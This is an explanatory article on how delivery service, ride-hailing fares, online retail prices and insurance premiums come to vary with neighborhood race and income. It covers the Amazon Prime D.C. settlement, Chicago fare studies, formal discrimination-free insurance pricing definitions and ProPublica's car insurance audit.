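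In 2021, more than 72% of Prime packages in Washington, D.C., ZIP codes 20019 and 20020 arrived within two days of checkout. In 2023, the share was 25% in 20019 and 24% in 20020. Across the city, the share rose to more than 74% over the same period, so a citywide problem, such as a shortage of drivers, cannot explain the drop. About 48,000 Prime members lived in the two ZIP codes and paid the full price, which had been $139 a year or $14.99 a month since 2022.

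Low demand does not explain the change either. According to the city's case, as reported by Hadero (2024) in *Lawsuit* for the Associated Press, nearly half the population of the two ZIP codes belonged to Prime, and members there had ordered more than 4.5 million packages in four years, or over 3,000 a day. The concentration of members, the first reason Amazon gave in 2016, should have favored these neighborhoods. The city also said that residents were more likely to depend on Amazon because they had fewer shops and services nearby.

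Amazon cited driver safety, not cost, as its reason for the change. Its spokesperson, Kelly Nantel, said there had been "specific and targeted acts against drivers delivering Amazon packages" in the area. She called the change a "deliberate choice" made solely to protect drivers, and said the claim that Amazon's practices were discriminatory or deceptive was "categorically false". She also said Amazon had offered to work with the attorney general to reduce crime in the area.

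The statement gave no number of incidents, so readers could not compare the risk with the risk elsewhere in the city or tell whether the incidents were concentrated on a few streets. If they were, excluding two entire ZIP codes slowed deliveries for many people who lived nowhere near the danger. UPS and postal workers continued to deliver on the same streets. This weakens the safety argument if thieves will rob any delivery driver, but less so if Amazon's branded vehicles attracted them.

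Amazon also said that since 2022 it had delivered nearly 1.5 million Prime-eligible products to members in the two ZIP codes within two days. This does not contradict the city's percentages, because Amazon did not give the total number of products it had delivered there, one package can contain several products, and the exclusion began only in mid-2022.

The percentages come from one party to a lawsuit that was settled without a trial to test them. An independent researcher could check delivery speeds by entering addresses from across a city on Amazon's website and recording the promised dates, although this would not reveal late parcels. Repeating Bloomberg's method would not be enough, because a list of eligible ZIP codes can stay the same while deliveries to some of them become much slower.

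### Why the city sued for deception

The District of Columbia's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, sued Amazon in December 2024 under the Consumer Protection Procedures Act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. He alleged that Amazon had advertised fast delivery to people in the two ZIP codes and charged them for it without telling them about the exclusion. Amazon's representatives allegedly told members who complained that the delays were "never on purpose" or implied that they were isolated problems beyond the company's control. Amazon replied that customers could always see an estimated delivery date while shopping. The city countered that shoppers learned of the limits only after they had joined Prime.

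Schwalb's office objected to Amazon's failure to tell customers about the exclusion, not to the exclusion itself. Its press release said that companies may legally change their operations to protect employees if they tell customers how the change will affect service. If Amazon had announced the exclusion in 2022, the city would have had little basis for this claim, even though deliveries to two mostly Black ZIP codes would have been just as slow. The city did not need to prove anything about race, and the case left open whether discrimination law could have applied to the exclusion.

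Amazon ended the exclusion in April 2026, and on October 1 Schwalb announced an $8.25 million settlement. *DC AG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026), a post on the Washington blog PoPville, reprints his statement. Amazon will refund $7.25 million in membership fees and pay the District a $1 million penalty. According to the announcement, affected residents will get back nearly half of what they paid for Prime during the exclusion. But at the full annual price, 48,000 members would have paid about $26 million over those 46 months, and $7.25 million is less than a third of that. Some of them probably joined late, left early or paid a reduced fee, which may account for the difference.

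Under the settlement, Amazon can still exclude ZIP codes in the District, but safeguards will let customers make informed decisions about their memberships. These safeguards could make exclusions less attractive to the company, because members who know their deliveries will be slower can cancel. They offer less to residents who have few shops nearby and no better delivery service to switch to.

The Washington case is stronger evidence about delivery companies than about algorithms. The attorney general described the exclusion as an internal company decision, Amazon called it a deliberate choice, and neither said that software had selected the ZIP codes. Amazon may have used a model to assess the risk to drivers, but no public evidence shows that it did. If a manager rules out a ZIP code, a routing optimizer treats that as a constraint and plans around the area, however many orders come from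 it.

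## How fares and online prices come to vary with neighborhood race and income

Amazon charged every Prime member the same fee but gave some neighborhoods less service. Ride-hailing companies and some online shops instead charge different prices for the same service depending on the address. Two pricing rules can make those prices differ by race and income. One raises the fare when drivers are scarce, and the other raises the price where customers have few alternatives.

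### When drivers are scarce

Under scarcity pricing, which Uber calls surge pricing, software compares the number of ride requests in an area with the number of available drivers nearby. If requests exceed drivers, it raises the fare until enough riders give up or wait. The higher fare may also attract drivers from elsewhere, whose arrival brings the fare back down.

The size of the increase depends on the ratio of requests to drivers, so fares can rise more in a quiet area than in a busy one. For requests to match drivers, a downtown with 200 requests and 190 drivers has to lose 5% of its requests, and a residential neighborhood with 20 requests and 15 drivers has to lose 25%. If each 1% added to the fare deters 0.5% of riders, the fare rises by 10% downtown and 50% in the neighborhood.

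How much fares rise when drivers are scarce also depends on how easily riders can do without the ride. If the neighborhood has no train and few residents own cars, each 1% increase in the fare might put off only 0.25% of riders, so the fare would have to double to put off a quarter of them. As with prices based on distance to a warehouse, this requires no proxy for race, but the shortage itself may have a racial cause if drivers stay away because of who lives there.

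### Charging more where customers have few alternatives

Economists use "price discrimination" for charging customers different prices for reasons other than cost, whether or not race is involved. The most profitable price depends on the customers' price elasticity ε, which is the percentage of sales a seller loses when it raises the price by 1%. Let p be the price and c the cost of one sale. A 1% increase earns an extra 1% of p on each sale, but it loses ε% of the sales, each of which was earning p − c. Raising the price stops paying when the gain equals the loss, so p = ε(p − c), which gives the markup rule:

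(p − c)/p = 1/ε.

In this invented example, a ride costs the company $10 to provide in either of two neighborhoods. Northside has a train station, so its riders are sensitive to price, with an elasticity of 5, and the rule gives a fare of $12.50. Southside has no station, and its riders have an elasticity of 2.5, so the fare there is $16.67. If Southside is also the poorer neighborhood, then the poorer neighborhood pays $4.17 more for the same ride.

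Low incomes, by contrast, tend to lower prices, because people with little to spend are often quicker to give up a purchase. If low incomes raised Southside's elasticity to 4, its fare would be $13.33, still above Northside's. At an elasticity of 6, its fare would be $12, below Northside's. A profit-maximizing seller can therefore charge more in either rich or poor areas.

### The Chicago fare study

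Much of the evidence on ride-hailing comes from Chicago, which requires the companies to disclose their fares. In *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, Pandey and Caliskan (2020) started with about 100 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019 and kept about 68 million after removing shared rides and trips with missing data. The records include the census tracts where each trip began and ended but nothing about the rider. Pandey and Caliskan averaged the fare per mile in each of 1,159 tracts and compared the averages with census data on the residents.

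For each characteristic, such as the non-white share of the population, they divided the tracts at a threshold t and calculated an effect size:

d = (mean fare per mile in tracts below t − mean in tracts above t) / standard deviation.

They repeated this comparison at many thresholds and took a weighted average of the results. Tracts below t are the whiter ones, so a negative d means that fares were lower in whiter tracts. For drop-offs, the combined effect size was −0.32 for non-white share and −0.28 for the share of residents in poverty. For pickups, it was −0.22 and −0.19. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Fares were more strongly linked to age, with higher fares in tracts with younger residents, and most strongly linked to the number of trips.

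Scarcity pricing would explain the high fares in busy tracts, but tracts with more non-white or poor residents had higher fares despite fewer trips. Pandey and Caliskan call this an anomaly and suggest that drivers may avoid these areas, perhaps from fear of crime, or that the companies' bonuses draw drivers elsewhere. They could not test either idea because the city publishes data on completed rides but not on requests or available drivers. A driver shortage at the pickup point also would not directly explain why the gap was larger for drop-offs. A company might charge extra for trips to quiet areas because the driver will probably return without a passenger, but the public data cannot confirm this.

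Slow traffic may also explain the fare differences. Uber charges for time as well as distance, and trips to these tracts took longer per mile. The effect sizes for time per mile at drop-off were −0.31 for non-white share and −0.25 for poverty, almost the same as those for fares. But taxi meters also charge for time in traffic, and Pandey and Caliskan found no significant link between taxi fares per mile and either race or poverty, which counts against this explanation. Their taxi data covered only 820 tracts, however, so the two comparisons did not include all the same places.

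### What the average fare per mile can hide

Uber responded that correlation is not causation and that the analysis may have missed relevant factors such as land use, trip purpose and time of day, according to Block Club Chicago's *Uber, Lyft Charges More For Riders Going To Chicago's Non-White Neighborhoods* (2020). Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" and said race did not affect its pricing. Pandey and Caliskan agreed that their findings "cannot provide direct insights on causality".

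Both companies disputed the cause of the disparity, but its size is also uncertain because the study measured fares per mile. Short trips cost more per mile because every fare includes a fixed charge. For example, if a fare were $3 plus $1.50 per mile, a 2-mile trip would cost $3.00 per mile and a 10-mile trip would cost $1.80 per mile. A neighborhood where people mostly take short trips will therefore look more expensive even if everyone in the city pays the same rates.

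Figures in *Taxing Ride-sharing* (Leccese, 2024) suggest that this matters in Chicago. The table gives average fares for weekday trips between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m., in the weeks before January 6, 2020, from areas where at least 60% of residents were Black or at least 60% were white. The Loop is Chicago's downtown, and job centers are other areas with more than 10,000 jobs.

| Destination | Fare from Black areas | Per mile | Fare from white areas | Per mile |
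|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Loop | $16.40 | $2.28 | $13.87 | $3.17 |
| Job centers | $16.09 | $3.05 | $11.88 | $4.44 |
| Elsewhere | $12.72 | $3.99 | $15.25 | $3.34 |

In every row, the areas with the lower average fare have the higher price per mile, as expected if their trips were shorter. Weighting all of Leccese's averages by number of trips, including the averages for trips before 10 a.m., gives about $3.49 per mile from Black areas and $4.04 from white areas. Pandey and Caliskan found the opposite for pickups. The two analyses cover different months, and Leccese's areas leave out racially mixed neighborhoods. The weighting may also explain part of the difference, because Pandey and Caliskan compared tract averages, so a tract with few rides counted as much as one with many. Only 14% of the rides they examined were in mostly non-white neighborhoods.

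The combined effect size also doesn't show where the gap lies. In the chart that Pandey and Caliskan use to explain their method, the effect size is about −1.10 when tracts are split at 5% non-white, but only −0.15 when they are split at 60%. The gap was therefore largest between almost entirely white tracts, which had low fares, and all the others, and much smaller between mostly white and mostly non-white tracts.

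Leaving out shared rides may have made poorer areas look more expensive than they were for residents. Vice's *UberPool Fare Hikes Hit Low-Income Neighborhoods in Chicago Hardest, Analysis Shows* describes a Reuters analysis, which found that shared rides cost passengers less and that most bookings came from low-income, mostly Black and Hispanic neighborhoods. The analysis also found that shared-ride fares had risen sharply while single-ride fares stayed stable, a change that Pandey and Caliskan's data could not capture.

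Tract averages also cannot show what any individual paid. As Leccese points out, most ride-hailing users in a mostly Black area could be white. The study is evidence of a disparity between areas, but it cannot establish that Black riders paid more than white riders for the same trip.

### Chicago since 2020

Leccese studied how fares responded when Chicago raised its tax on single rides on January 6, 2020. The tax rose from $0.72 to $3.00 for daytime trips to or from downtown, and to $1.25 for other trips. Leccese compared fares before and after that date, using the same weeks a year earlier to account for the usual change after the holidays. In Black areas, the average fare including tax rose by $0.98, or 162% of the tax increase. In white areas it rose by $0.81, or 106%.

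Fares generally rose more where public transit was worse. For trips to the Loop, the increase was about $0.29 smaller for each additional train stop per square mile. This fits the idea that companies can charge more where riders have few alternatives.

The change in the number of trips fits the markup explanation less well. Morning fares to the Loop rose by about 14% from both Black and white areas, but trips fell by 17% from Black areas and by about 11% from white ones. If anything, riders in Black areas were more sensitive to price, which should have meant a lower markup under the markup rule. But the difference between the two declines is within the margin of error, and how much of a tax a company passes on depends on the shape of the demand curve as well as its elasticity. Leccese's results are therefore stronger evidence of a larger fare increase in Black areas than of its cause.

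In later data, downtown and the airports appear to be the expensive places. Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, calculated what riders paid per hour of driving in seven regions of Chicago. In 2019 riders paid about $60 in the central region and $55 on the Northwest Side, the cheapest region. By 2023 they paid $95 to $98 in the central region and $70 to $73 on the Far Southwest Side. These totals include taxes, and at four trips an hour the downtown tax would account for about $7 of the gap.

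That does not necessarily contradict Pandey and Caliskan, because they measured price by distance and Dang and colleagues measured it by time. Slow traffic raises the price per mile but lowers the price per hour. If trips to poor neighborhoods are slow, those neighborhoods can look expensive per mile but cheap per hour.

An analysis that accounts for both distance and time avoids this problem. *Chicago Ridehail Charts*, last updated in September 2026 on Tom Slee's website, estimates the base fare, price per mile and price per minute that best fit each month's trips. It then calculates how much actual fares from each area differ from those given by this common formula. Uber once used such a formula, but under "upfront pricing" it can set a separate price for each trip, based on many factors. The August version of the charts singles out the Loop, the affluent Near North Side and O'Hare airport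 as high-price areas. The charts do not compare areas by race, so there could be a smaller racial gap among the other neighborhoods.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, tested whether ride-hailing companies overcharge in general, but did not compare neighborhoods. They fitted a model to 81 million trips, nearly all from 2023, and used it to predict what the city's taxi trips would have cost with a ride-hailing company. The predicted fare was clearly lower than the taxi fare for about 15% of trips and clearly higher for less than 1%.

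### Staples and the nearest rival

Online shops have used location in a way closer to the markup rule. In December 2012 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the office supply chain Staples varied the prices on its website by location. Its reporters simulated visits from more than 42,000 ZIP codes, according to WORLD's *Only deal in town*. According to Newser's *Shopping Online?*, they found the same stapler priced at $14.29 and $15.79 for shoppers who lived a few miles apart. The financial firm Palisades Hudson, summarizing the investigation, says that prices varied for about a third of more than 1,000 products and that the discounts averaged 8%.

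Shoppers generally got the lower price if a rival's store was within about 20 miles. UPI (2012) reported that the areas with discounts also had higher average incomes. If competing chains had opened their stores where people had more money, a rule based only on distance to a rival would give richer areas the discount. A nearby rival gives shoppers an alternative whatever their income, so basing prices on that distance would not be proxy discrimination in the strict sense.

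Distance did not explain every price, however. According to an account carried by MacSurfer, Staples usually charged more in the Bronx, Manhattan and Staten Island than in Brooklyn and Queens, despite nearby competitors. Income does not obviously explain the difference either, since Manhattan is rich and the Bronx is poor. Staples said only that its prices reflected "a variety of factors", including "costs of doing business".

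### Princeton Review's regional prices

The Princeton Review, a test preparation company, charged different prices for the same online tutoring depending on the customer's ZIP code. Harvard students collected the prices for 32,989 ZIP codes in 2015 and published them in *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*. A 24-hour package cost $2,760 in 74% of the ZIP codes, $3,000 in 18% and $3,240 in 8%. The students argued that the price should be the same everywhere because the tutors came from the same group.

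The news organization ProPublica compared Princeton Review's prices with census data. Its article *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review* reports that the price of the most expensive course ranged from $6,600 to $8,400. Asians made up 4.9% of the US population but more than 8% of the population in areas with higher prices. According to the accompanying paper, *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting* (2015), Asians were 1.8 times as likely as non-Asians to get a higher price.

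Princeton Review tended to charge more in richer areas, the reverse of the pattern at Staples, but income did not fully explain the racial gap. ProPublica found that the gap persisted in lower-income neighborhoods, such as a ZIP code in Flushing, Queens, New York, according to the Oakdale Leader's *Asians paying more for Princeton Review ACT prep than other students*. The area was 70.5% Asian and had a median household income of $41,884.

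The company told ProPublica that its regional prices depended on business costs and local competition. According to Fortune (2015), it added that the expensive areas would also have more journalists, financial workers and Democratic voters, along with more of any other group concentrated in places like New York City. The map of prices partly supports this defense. The highest prices were in the Northeast, including parts of New York, and the middle prices were in bands across parts of California, Texas and the Midwest. Under regional pricing, Asians would be more likely to be charged high prices if they were concentrated in the expensive regions, even if the company had never considered race.

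A regional price can depend on race if the company set it by estimating what local families would pay. Suppose Asian families were willing to spend more on test preparation than other families with the same income and alternatives. Location would then predict what families would pay partly because it reflects the size of the area's Asian population, and charging more on that basis would be proxy discrimination in the strict sense. Comparing heavily Asian ZIP codes with others in the same region would test whether prices followed ethnicity there, but finding out why the company charged more in one region than another would require its own data.

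### Different prices for individual shoppers

Staples and the Princeton Review set prices by area, so outsiders could check them by entering ZIP codes. Prices that vary between individuals are harder to check, because researchers need many people to look at the same product at once. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, a policy group, published such a study of the grocery delivery service Instacart. Volunteers who looked up the same items at the same store at the same time often saw different prices, with gaps of up to 23% on some items. Instacart said the differences came from randomized price tests that used no personal or demographic data, and it ended the tests later that month.

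If the prices really were random, no racial or income group would have paid more on average. But a shop can also use a randomized test to measure how many sales it loses at each price, which is the elasticity in the markup rule. A supermarket chain that ran the test separately at each of its stores could learn where shoppers had nowhere else to buy food and charge more there.

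## Formal definitions of proxy discrimination in insurance pricing

Insurance pricing is easier to describe than ride-hailing pricing because most of a premium is an estimate of what the customer's claims will cost. This has let insurance mathematicians define exactly when a permitted variable stands in for a protected attribute. Their definition generalizes the test described earlier, which adds race to a pricing model.

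### Three prices for one policy

*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) is the usual starting point. Let Y be the cost of a customer's claims, X the characteristics the insurer may use, such as age or address, and D the protected attribute. The law usually sets the division between X and D, and the formulas take it as given.

The *best-estimate price* uses all the information:

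μ(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d].

This price is the average cost of claims among customers who have characteristics x and belong to group d. It predicts claims with the smallest average squared error of any price calculated from X and D, but it explicitly varies by group.

The *unawareness price* leaves out the protected attribute:

μ(x) = E[Y | X = x].

A company that deletes the race column and fits a model to everything else is estimating this price. It can also be written as

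μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) · P(d | x),

where the sum runs over the groups and P(d | x) is the share of group d among customers with characteristics x. The unawareness price is therefore an average of the best-estimate prices, weighted by how likely such a customer is to belong to each group. A model fitted without D never calculates P(d | x), but its prices come out as if it had. In this sense a blind model infers group membership.

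The *discrimination-free price* keeps the best-estimate prices and changes the weights:

h*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) · P*(d).

The weights P*(d) are the same for every customer. The simplest choice is each group's share of all the insurer's customers. An address can still raise the price if claims there cost more within each group, but not because it suggests which group the customer belongs to.

The formula removes only this inference, so its name overstates what it does. Lindholm and colleagues say that their notion of discrimination does not try to correct for historical or current injustices. It also differs slightly from Prince and Schwarcz's definition, which requires a practice to disproportionately harm a protected group. Lindholm and colleagues also count inferences that favor the group.

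### Two districts

Suppose an insurer has the same number of customers in two districts, North and South. Group B makes up 20% of the customers in North and 80% in South, and everyone else belongs to group A. The insurer may set prices by district but not by group.

Suppose first that claims cost $400 a year for a member of group A and $600 for a member of group B, in either district. The unawareness price is 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 600 = $440 in North and 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 600 = $560 in South. District does not affect anyone's claims, so the whole $120 difference arises because district is a proxy for group. Each group makes up half of all customers, so the discrimination-free price is 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 600 = $500 in both districts.

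Now suppose that claims cost $400 in North and $560 in South for both groups. Averaging over the groups changes nothing, so all three prices are $400 in North and $560 in South. There is no proxy discrimination by this definition, because the district reflects a real difference in cost, like the distance to the warehouse in the earlier delivery example. But most of group B lives in South, so its members pay 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 560 = $528 on average, compared with $432 for members of group A.

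That $96 gap is larger than the $72 gap produced by proxy discrimination. When claims depended only on the group, the unawareness price averaged $536 for group B and $464 for group A. Someone who compared the two insurers only by their gaps in average prices would conclude that the wrong one was discriminating by proxy.

*What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) restates the definition so that it applies to any pricing method. A method avoids proxy discrimination if its prices would stay the same however customers moved between the districts, provided that the size of each district, the size of each group and the claims costs of each kind of customer did not change. If half the customers in each district belonged to group B, the unawareness prices of $440 and $560 would both become $500, so they fail this test. The prices of $400 and $560 would not change.

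The unawareness price involves proxy discrimination in a given portfolio only if X carries information about D and the best-estimate price differs between groups among customers with the same X. Segregation makes the first condition likely when X includes addresses. The second depends on claims, so data on where each group lives can't establish it.

A permitted variable can also both predict claims itself and act as a proxy for a protected characteristic. In a small invented health insurance portfolio from the 2022 paper, women are 85% of the smokers but only 30% of the non-smokers, and they claim more often than men. If the insurer ignores gender, smokers appear to make 30% more claims than non-smokers (0.229 against 0.176 claims per person). If it instead averages the claim rates for men and women using the same weights for smokers and non-smokers, the difference is 9% (0.200 against 0.184).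 The insurer can still charge smokers more, but most of the original surcharge was due to the higher share of women among smokers.

### Why avoiding proxies does not equalize average prices

*Demographic parity* requires prices to have the same distribution, and therefore the same average, in every group. It can conflict with removing proxy discrimination, as a third pattern of claims shows. Suppose claims in South cost $400 for group A and $600 for group B, and claims in North cost $120 more for each group. The unawareness price is then $560 in both districts.

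| What claims depend on | Unawareness price (North / South) | Average paid (A / B) | Discrimination-free price (North / South) | Average paid (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | $440 / $560 | $464 / $536 | $500 / $500 | $500 / $500 |
| District only | $400 / $560 | $432 / $528 | $400 / $560 | $432 / $528 |
| Both | $560 / $560 | $560 / $560 | $620 / $500 | $596 / $524 |

In the last row everyone pays the same, so the unawareness price satisfies demographic parity. The prices are equal only because North's smaller share of group B happens to offset its higher risk. Removing the proxy effect raises the price in North, where most of group A lives, so group A pays $72 more than group B on average.

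*What is fair?* proves that neither property implies the other. In one of its examples, expected claims equal the customer's age for both women and men, and the men are ten years older on average. All three formulas give a price equal to age, so men pay 10 more on average. At each age, men's claims also vary more widely than women's around the same mean, and the price then fails two other common criteria. *Equalized odds* requires prices not to depend on group among customers with the same claims, and *predictive parity* requires claims not to depend on group among customers who pay the same price.

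Equalizing the groups' average prices also has drawbacks. When claims depend only on the district, district-based prices can give both groups the same average only if the price is $480 everywhere. Customers in North would then pay $80 more than their claims cost. The insurer could instead add $48 to every price for group A and take $48 off every price for group B. Both groups would pay $480 on average, but two neighbors in South with identical expected claims would pay $608 and $512 because they belong to different groups. Lindholm and colleagues make the same criticism of more elaborate methods, which transform each group's data or prices until the distributions match. The transformation depends on the customer's group, so it may reintroduce direct discrimination.

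Demographic parity would also force different insurers to use different variables. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, a 2022 note, Lindholm and colleagues compare two companies whose customers' claims follow the same pattern. The variable that predicts claims is slightly correlated with the protected attribute in the first company but not in the second, so only the second could use it. That seems hard to defend when the variable measures risk equally well in both, although a legislator who cares mainly about what each group pays might accept it.

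### Why fitting requires the protected attribute

The insurer needs the protected attribute to estimate μ(x, d), the cost of each group's claims at each value of X. After that, a customer can get a discrimination-free quote without stating the attribute.

An insurer that records only districts and claims cannot calculate discrimination-free prices. When claims depend only on the group, it sees average costs of $440 in North and $560 in South. It would see the same averages if claims cost $440 for everyone in North and $560 for everyone in South. The discrimination-free price would be $500 in both districts in the first case, but $440 in North and $560 in South in the second. A regulator testing the insurer's prices without group data would have the same problem.

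If the insurer has group data, it can fit a model for each group and average the results, or it can reweight its records. *What is fair?* shows that giving each record the weight P(d)/P(d | x) and then fitting a model without D produces the same price. In North, each member of group B would count 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each member of group A 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, so the weighted average claim there would be $500.

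Both methods fail under complete segregation. The 2022 paper gives the example of an insurer that prices by the type of college a customer attended and can't estimate the claims of men who went to a girls' college, because there are none. A district where every customer belongs to group B poses the same problem. The insurer can drop the variable or assume that the groups' claims differ by the same percentage everywhere, but it has no data from that district to check the assumption.

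Insurers may also have the protected attribute for only some customers. In *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (2022), Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that takes only permitted characteristics as inputs and returns one best-estimate price for each group. During fitting, the network also learns to predict the attribute for customers whose records lack it. On synthetic data with complete records, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. When many records were incomplete, it did much better than a network fitted only to the complete ones.

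### Randomized answers

*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026; first posted in 2025) proposes having a trusted third party fit the price without anyone knowing a customer's true group. The insurer sends the third party claims and permitted characteristics, possibly transformed. The third party holds answers about the protected attribute that have been deliberately randomized, so that each answer is true only with a known probability π.

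Suppose π is 80% and claims depend only on the group. Of 1,000 customers in North, 320 would be recorded as group B, but only 160 of them would be real members and the other 160 would be from group A. Their claims would average $500, which understates group B's true cost of $600. The third party knows how often answers are false, so it can calculate from the totals that group B has 200 real members with claims of $600 each. Zhang and colleagues build the same kind of correction into the error measure that a model minimizes during fitting, so the correction works with many types of model.

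Working backwards magnifies chance errors in the totals. For two groups the factor is 1/(2π − 1), where π is the share of true answers. The factor is 1.25 at 90%, 1.67 at 80% and 2.5 at 70%. At 50% the answers carry no information. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, accuracy fell only a little between 90% and 80% but much more between 80% and 70%.

If π is unknown, the third party can estimate it from customers whose other characteristics leave no doubt about their group. Underestimating π is worse than overestimating it because the correction becomes too strong. In a test on 1,338 US health insurance records, with sex as the protected attribute, the estimate was too low at all three noise levels. The method reduces the privacy problem, but somebody still has to collect the answers, and a small insurer may not have enough customers to offset the noise.

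### Prices that ignore small changes in the protected attribute

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, instead require that a slight change in the protected attribute leave the premium unchanged. They replace the real probabilities of outcomes with the closest set of probabilities that meets this requirement. They also require expected claims at each value of X to stay the same, to prevent one set of customers from subsidizing another.

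This second requirement limits what the method can do about proxies. The method cannot change a premium equal to expected claims, so the prices of $440 and $560 would remain. It can change only the extra amount that an insurer charges for the risk of unusually large claims. Miao and Pesenti leave indirect discrimination to future research, so their price is not a substitute for the discrimination-free price, despite the similar name.

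In their simulation of a car insurance portfolio, making the premium insensitive to gender alone raised its average sensitivity to marital status from 1.39 to 1.65. Requiring insensitivity to both attributes brought both sensitivities to zero, but such a solution does not always exist when there are several protected attributes.

### Cross-subsidy, adverse selection and the choice of weights

One objection to the discrimination-free price is that some customers pay for others' claims. When claims depend only on the group, a member of group A costs the insurer $400 but pays $464 under the unawareness price and $500 under the discrimination-free price, so the subsidy rises from $64 to $100. Any ban on pricing by group involves some subsidy of this kind, so the dispute is about its size.

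Adverse selection is a more practical problem. If the insurer charges $500 everywhere, it collects $60 more than it pays in claims on each customer in North and loses $60 on each one in South. A rival that sells only in North could charge $470 and attract those customers, leaving the first insurer with the customers in South, on whom it loses money.

The rival could even follow the discrimination-free formula. Only 20% of its customers would belong to group B, so weighting by its own customers would give a price of $440. An insurer left with only South would charge $560. Together they would recreate the unawareness prices, although neither uses the district in its formula. Requiring all insurers to use equal weights would not help if they then rescaled their prices to match their total claims. Preventing this would require a rule about where insurers sell. Lindholm and colleagues name adverse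 selection as a risk but do not estimate its size, which would depend on how readily customers switch.

The choice of weights can matter even without a rival. In the smoking example, the smoking surcharge is 13% with all the weight on women, 5% with all the weight on men, and 9% with each gender weighted by its share of the portfolio. With the portfolio weights, however, prices cover only 110.77 of the 112 claims. Lindholm and colleagues suggest adding the same amount to every price, raising all prices by the same percentage, or changing the weights, but the definition doesn't determine which correction is fairest. In this example, raising the weight on women from their actual share of 44.8% to 48.3% closes the shortfall.

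The discrimination-free price also predicts claims less accurately. In a simulated health portfolio in *What is fair?*, the mean squared error was 100 for the price that included gender, 197 for the unawareness price and 218 for the discrimination-free price. Most of the loss of accuracy came from leaving gender out of the price, which a ban on using gender would require anyway.

Another difficulty is that the definition depends on which permitted variables the insurer has recorded. Suppose the groups' claims differ only because of mileage. Low-mileage drivers cost $300 and high-mileage drivers $700, and 25% of group A and 75% of group B drive high mileages. Without mileage data, claims seem to depend only on the group, and the discrimination-free price is $500 for everyone. Once the insurer records mileage, it can charge low-mileage drivers $300 and high-mileage drivers $700 without proxy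 discrimination under this definition. Group A then pays $400 on average and group B pays $600.

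## What audits of car insurance premiums found

Calculating a discrimination-free price requires claims records and data on each customer's group, and outsiders rarely have both. Journalists and regulators who audit car insurance have usually asked the simpler question of whether minority drivers, or people in minority areas, pay more than their claims would justify. Their answers differ, largely because they measured risk in different ways.

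### One driver in thousands of ZIP codes

The best-known audit is ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, published with Consumer Reports in April 2017. The reporters asked every state and Washington, D.C., for claims data by ZIP code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied any.

ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* explains the method. The reporters bought price quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents, who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. Only her address changed. They studied liability insurance, which pays for the injuries and damage a driver causes to others. For each ZIP code, they measured risk as

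average loss = liability payouts by all insurers / number of cars insured.

For each insurer, the reporters fitted two smooth curves of premium against average loss, one for minority ZIP codes and one for the rest. If average loss fully captured the risk and insurers priced only by risk, the two curves would coincide. The reporters then divided the average premium on the minority curve by the average premium on the other, using only ZIP codes with average losses above $250 per car ($200 in Illinois).

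| State | Minority ZIP codes | Insurers charging over 10% more there | Where the gap appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | over 50% minority | 33 of 34 | at all levels of risk |
| Missouri | over 50% minority | 21 of 25 | in the riskiest ZIP codes |
| Texas | over 66% minority | 9 of 18 | in the riskiest ZIP codes |
| California | over 66% minority, with low incomes and many uninsured drivers | 8 of 21 | in the riskiest ZIP codes |

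The results were similar for 43 other driver profiles. But some of the companies counted belong to the same group and charge nearly the same prices. The eight counted in California belong to three groups: Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and USAA.

The Illinois result depends heavily on comparing Chicago with the rest of the state. Since 1972, Illinois has required each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury coverage throughout Chicago, a rule legislators meant to help Black Chicagoans. Prices for property damage coverage can still vary. Within the city, only 8 of the 34 companies charged over 10% more in minority ZIP codes. State Farm's main company charged 19% more in minority ZIP codes across the state but no more in those within Chicago. About a third of the state's minority neighborhoods are in Chicago, where ProPublica found that many insurers charged high prices everywhere, whatever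 the risk. Black Chicagoans paid these insurers about the same as white Chicagoans but more than people in equally risky white areas elsewhere.

Geico was one of the exceptions. Insurers paid out less per car each year in East Garfield Park, a mostly minority neighborhood, than in Lake View, a largely white one ($172 versus $216), but Geico quoted the same driver a higher price in East Garfield Park ($409 versus $338).

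### Pooling ZIP codes with few policyholders

In California, ProPublica traced part of the gap to a rule about small samples. One bad crash can skew the average when an insurer has few customers in a ZIP code, so California requires a minimum amount of data, including claims from at least 6,000 accidents, before an insurer can rely on its own figures there. An insurer with less data must add the state's. If the combined data still fall short, it may pool the ZIP code with neighboring ones of its choice.

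Suppose a sparsely populated ZIP code has expected claims of $300 per car, and an insurer pools it with three neighbors of the same size, where expected claims are $160. All four get a rate based on the average, $195. A city ZIP code with the same $300 risk has enough claims to be rated on its own, so its drivers get a rate based on the full $300, which is 54% more.

California's sparse ZIP codes tend to be rural and relatively white, so pooling them with neighbors can give risky white areas lower prices than equally risky minority ones. Pooling is not proxy discrimination in the strict sense, because small samples are unreliable whoever lives in the area. The choice of neighbors is harder to defend. Some insurers used clustering algorithms to form the groups, and others did not disclose their methods.

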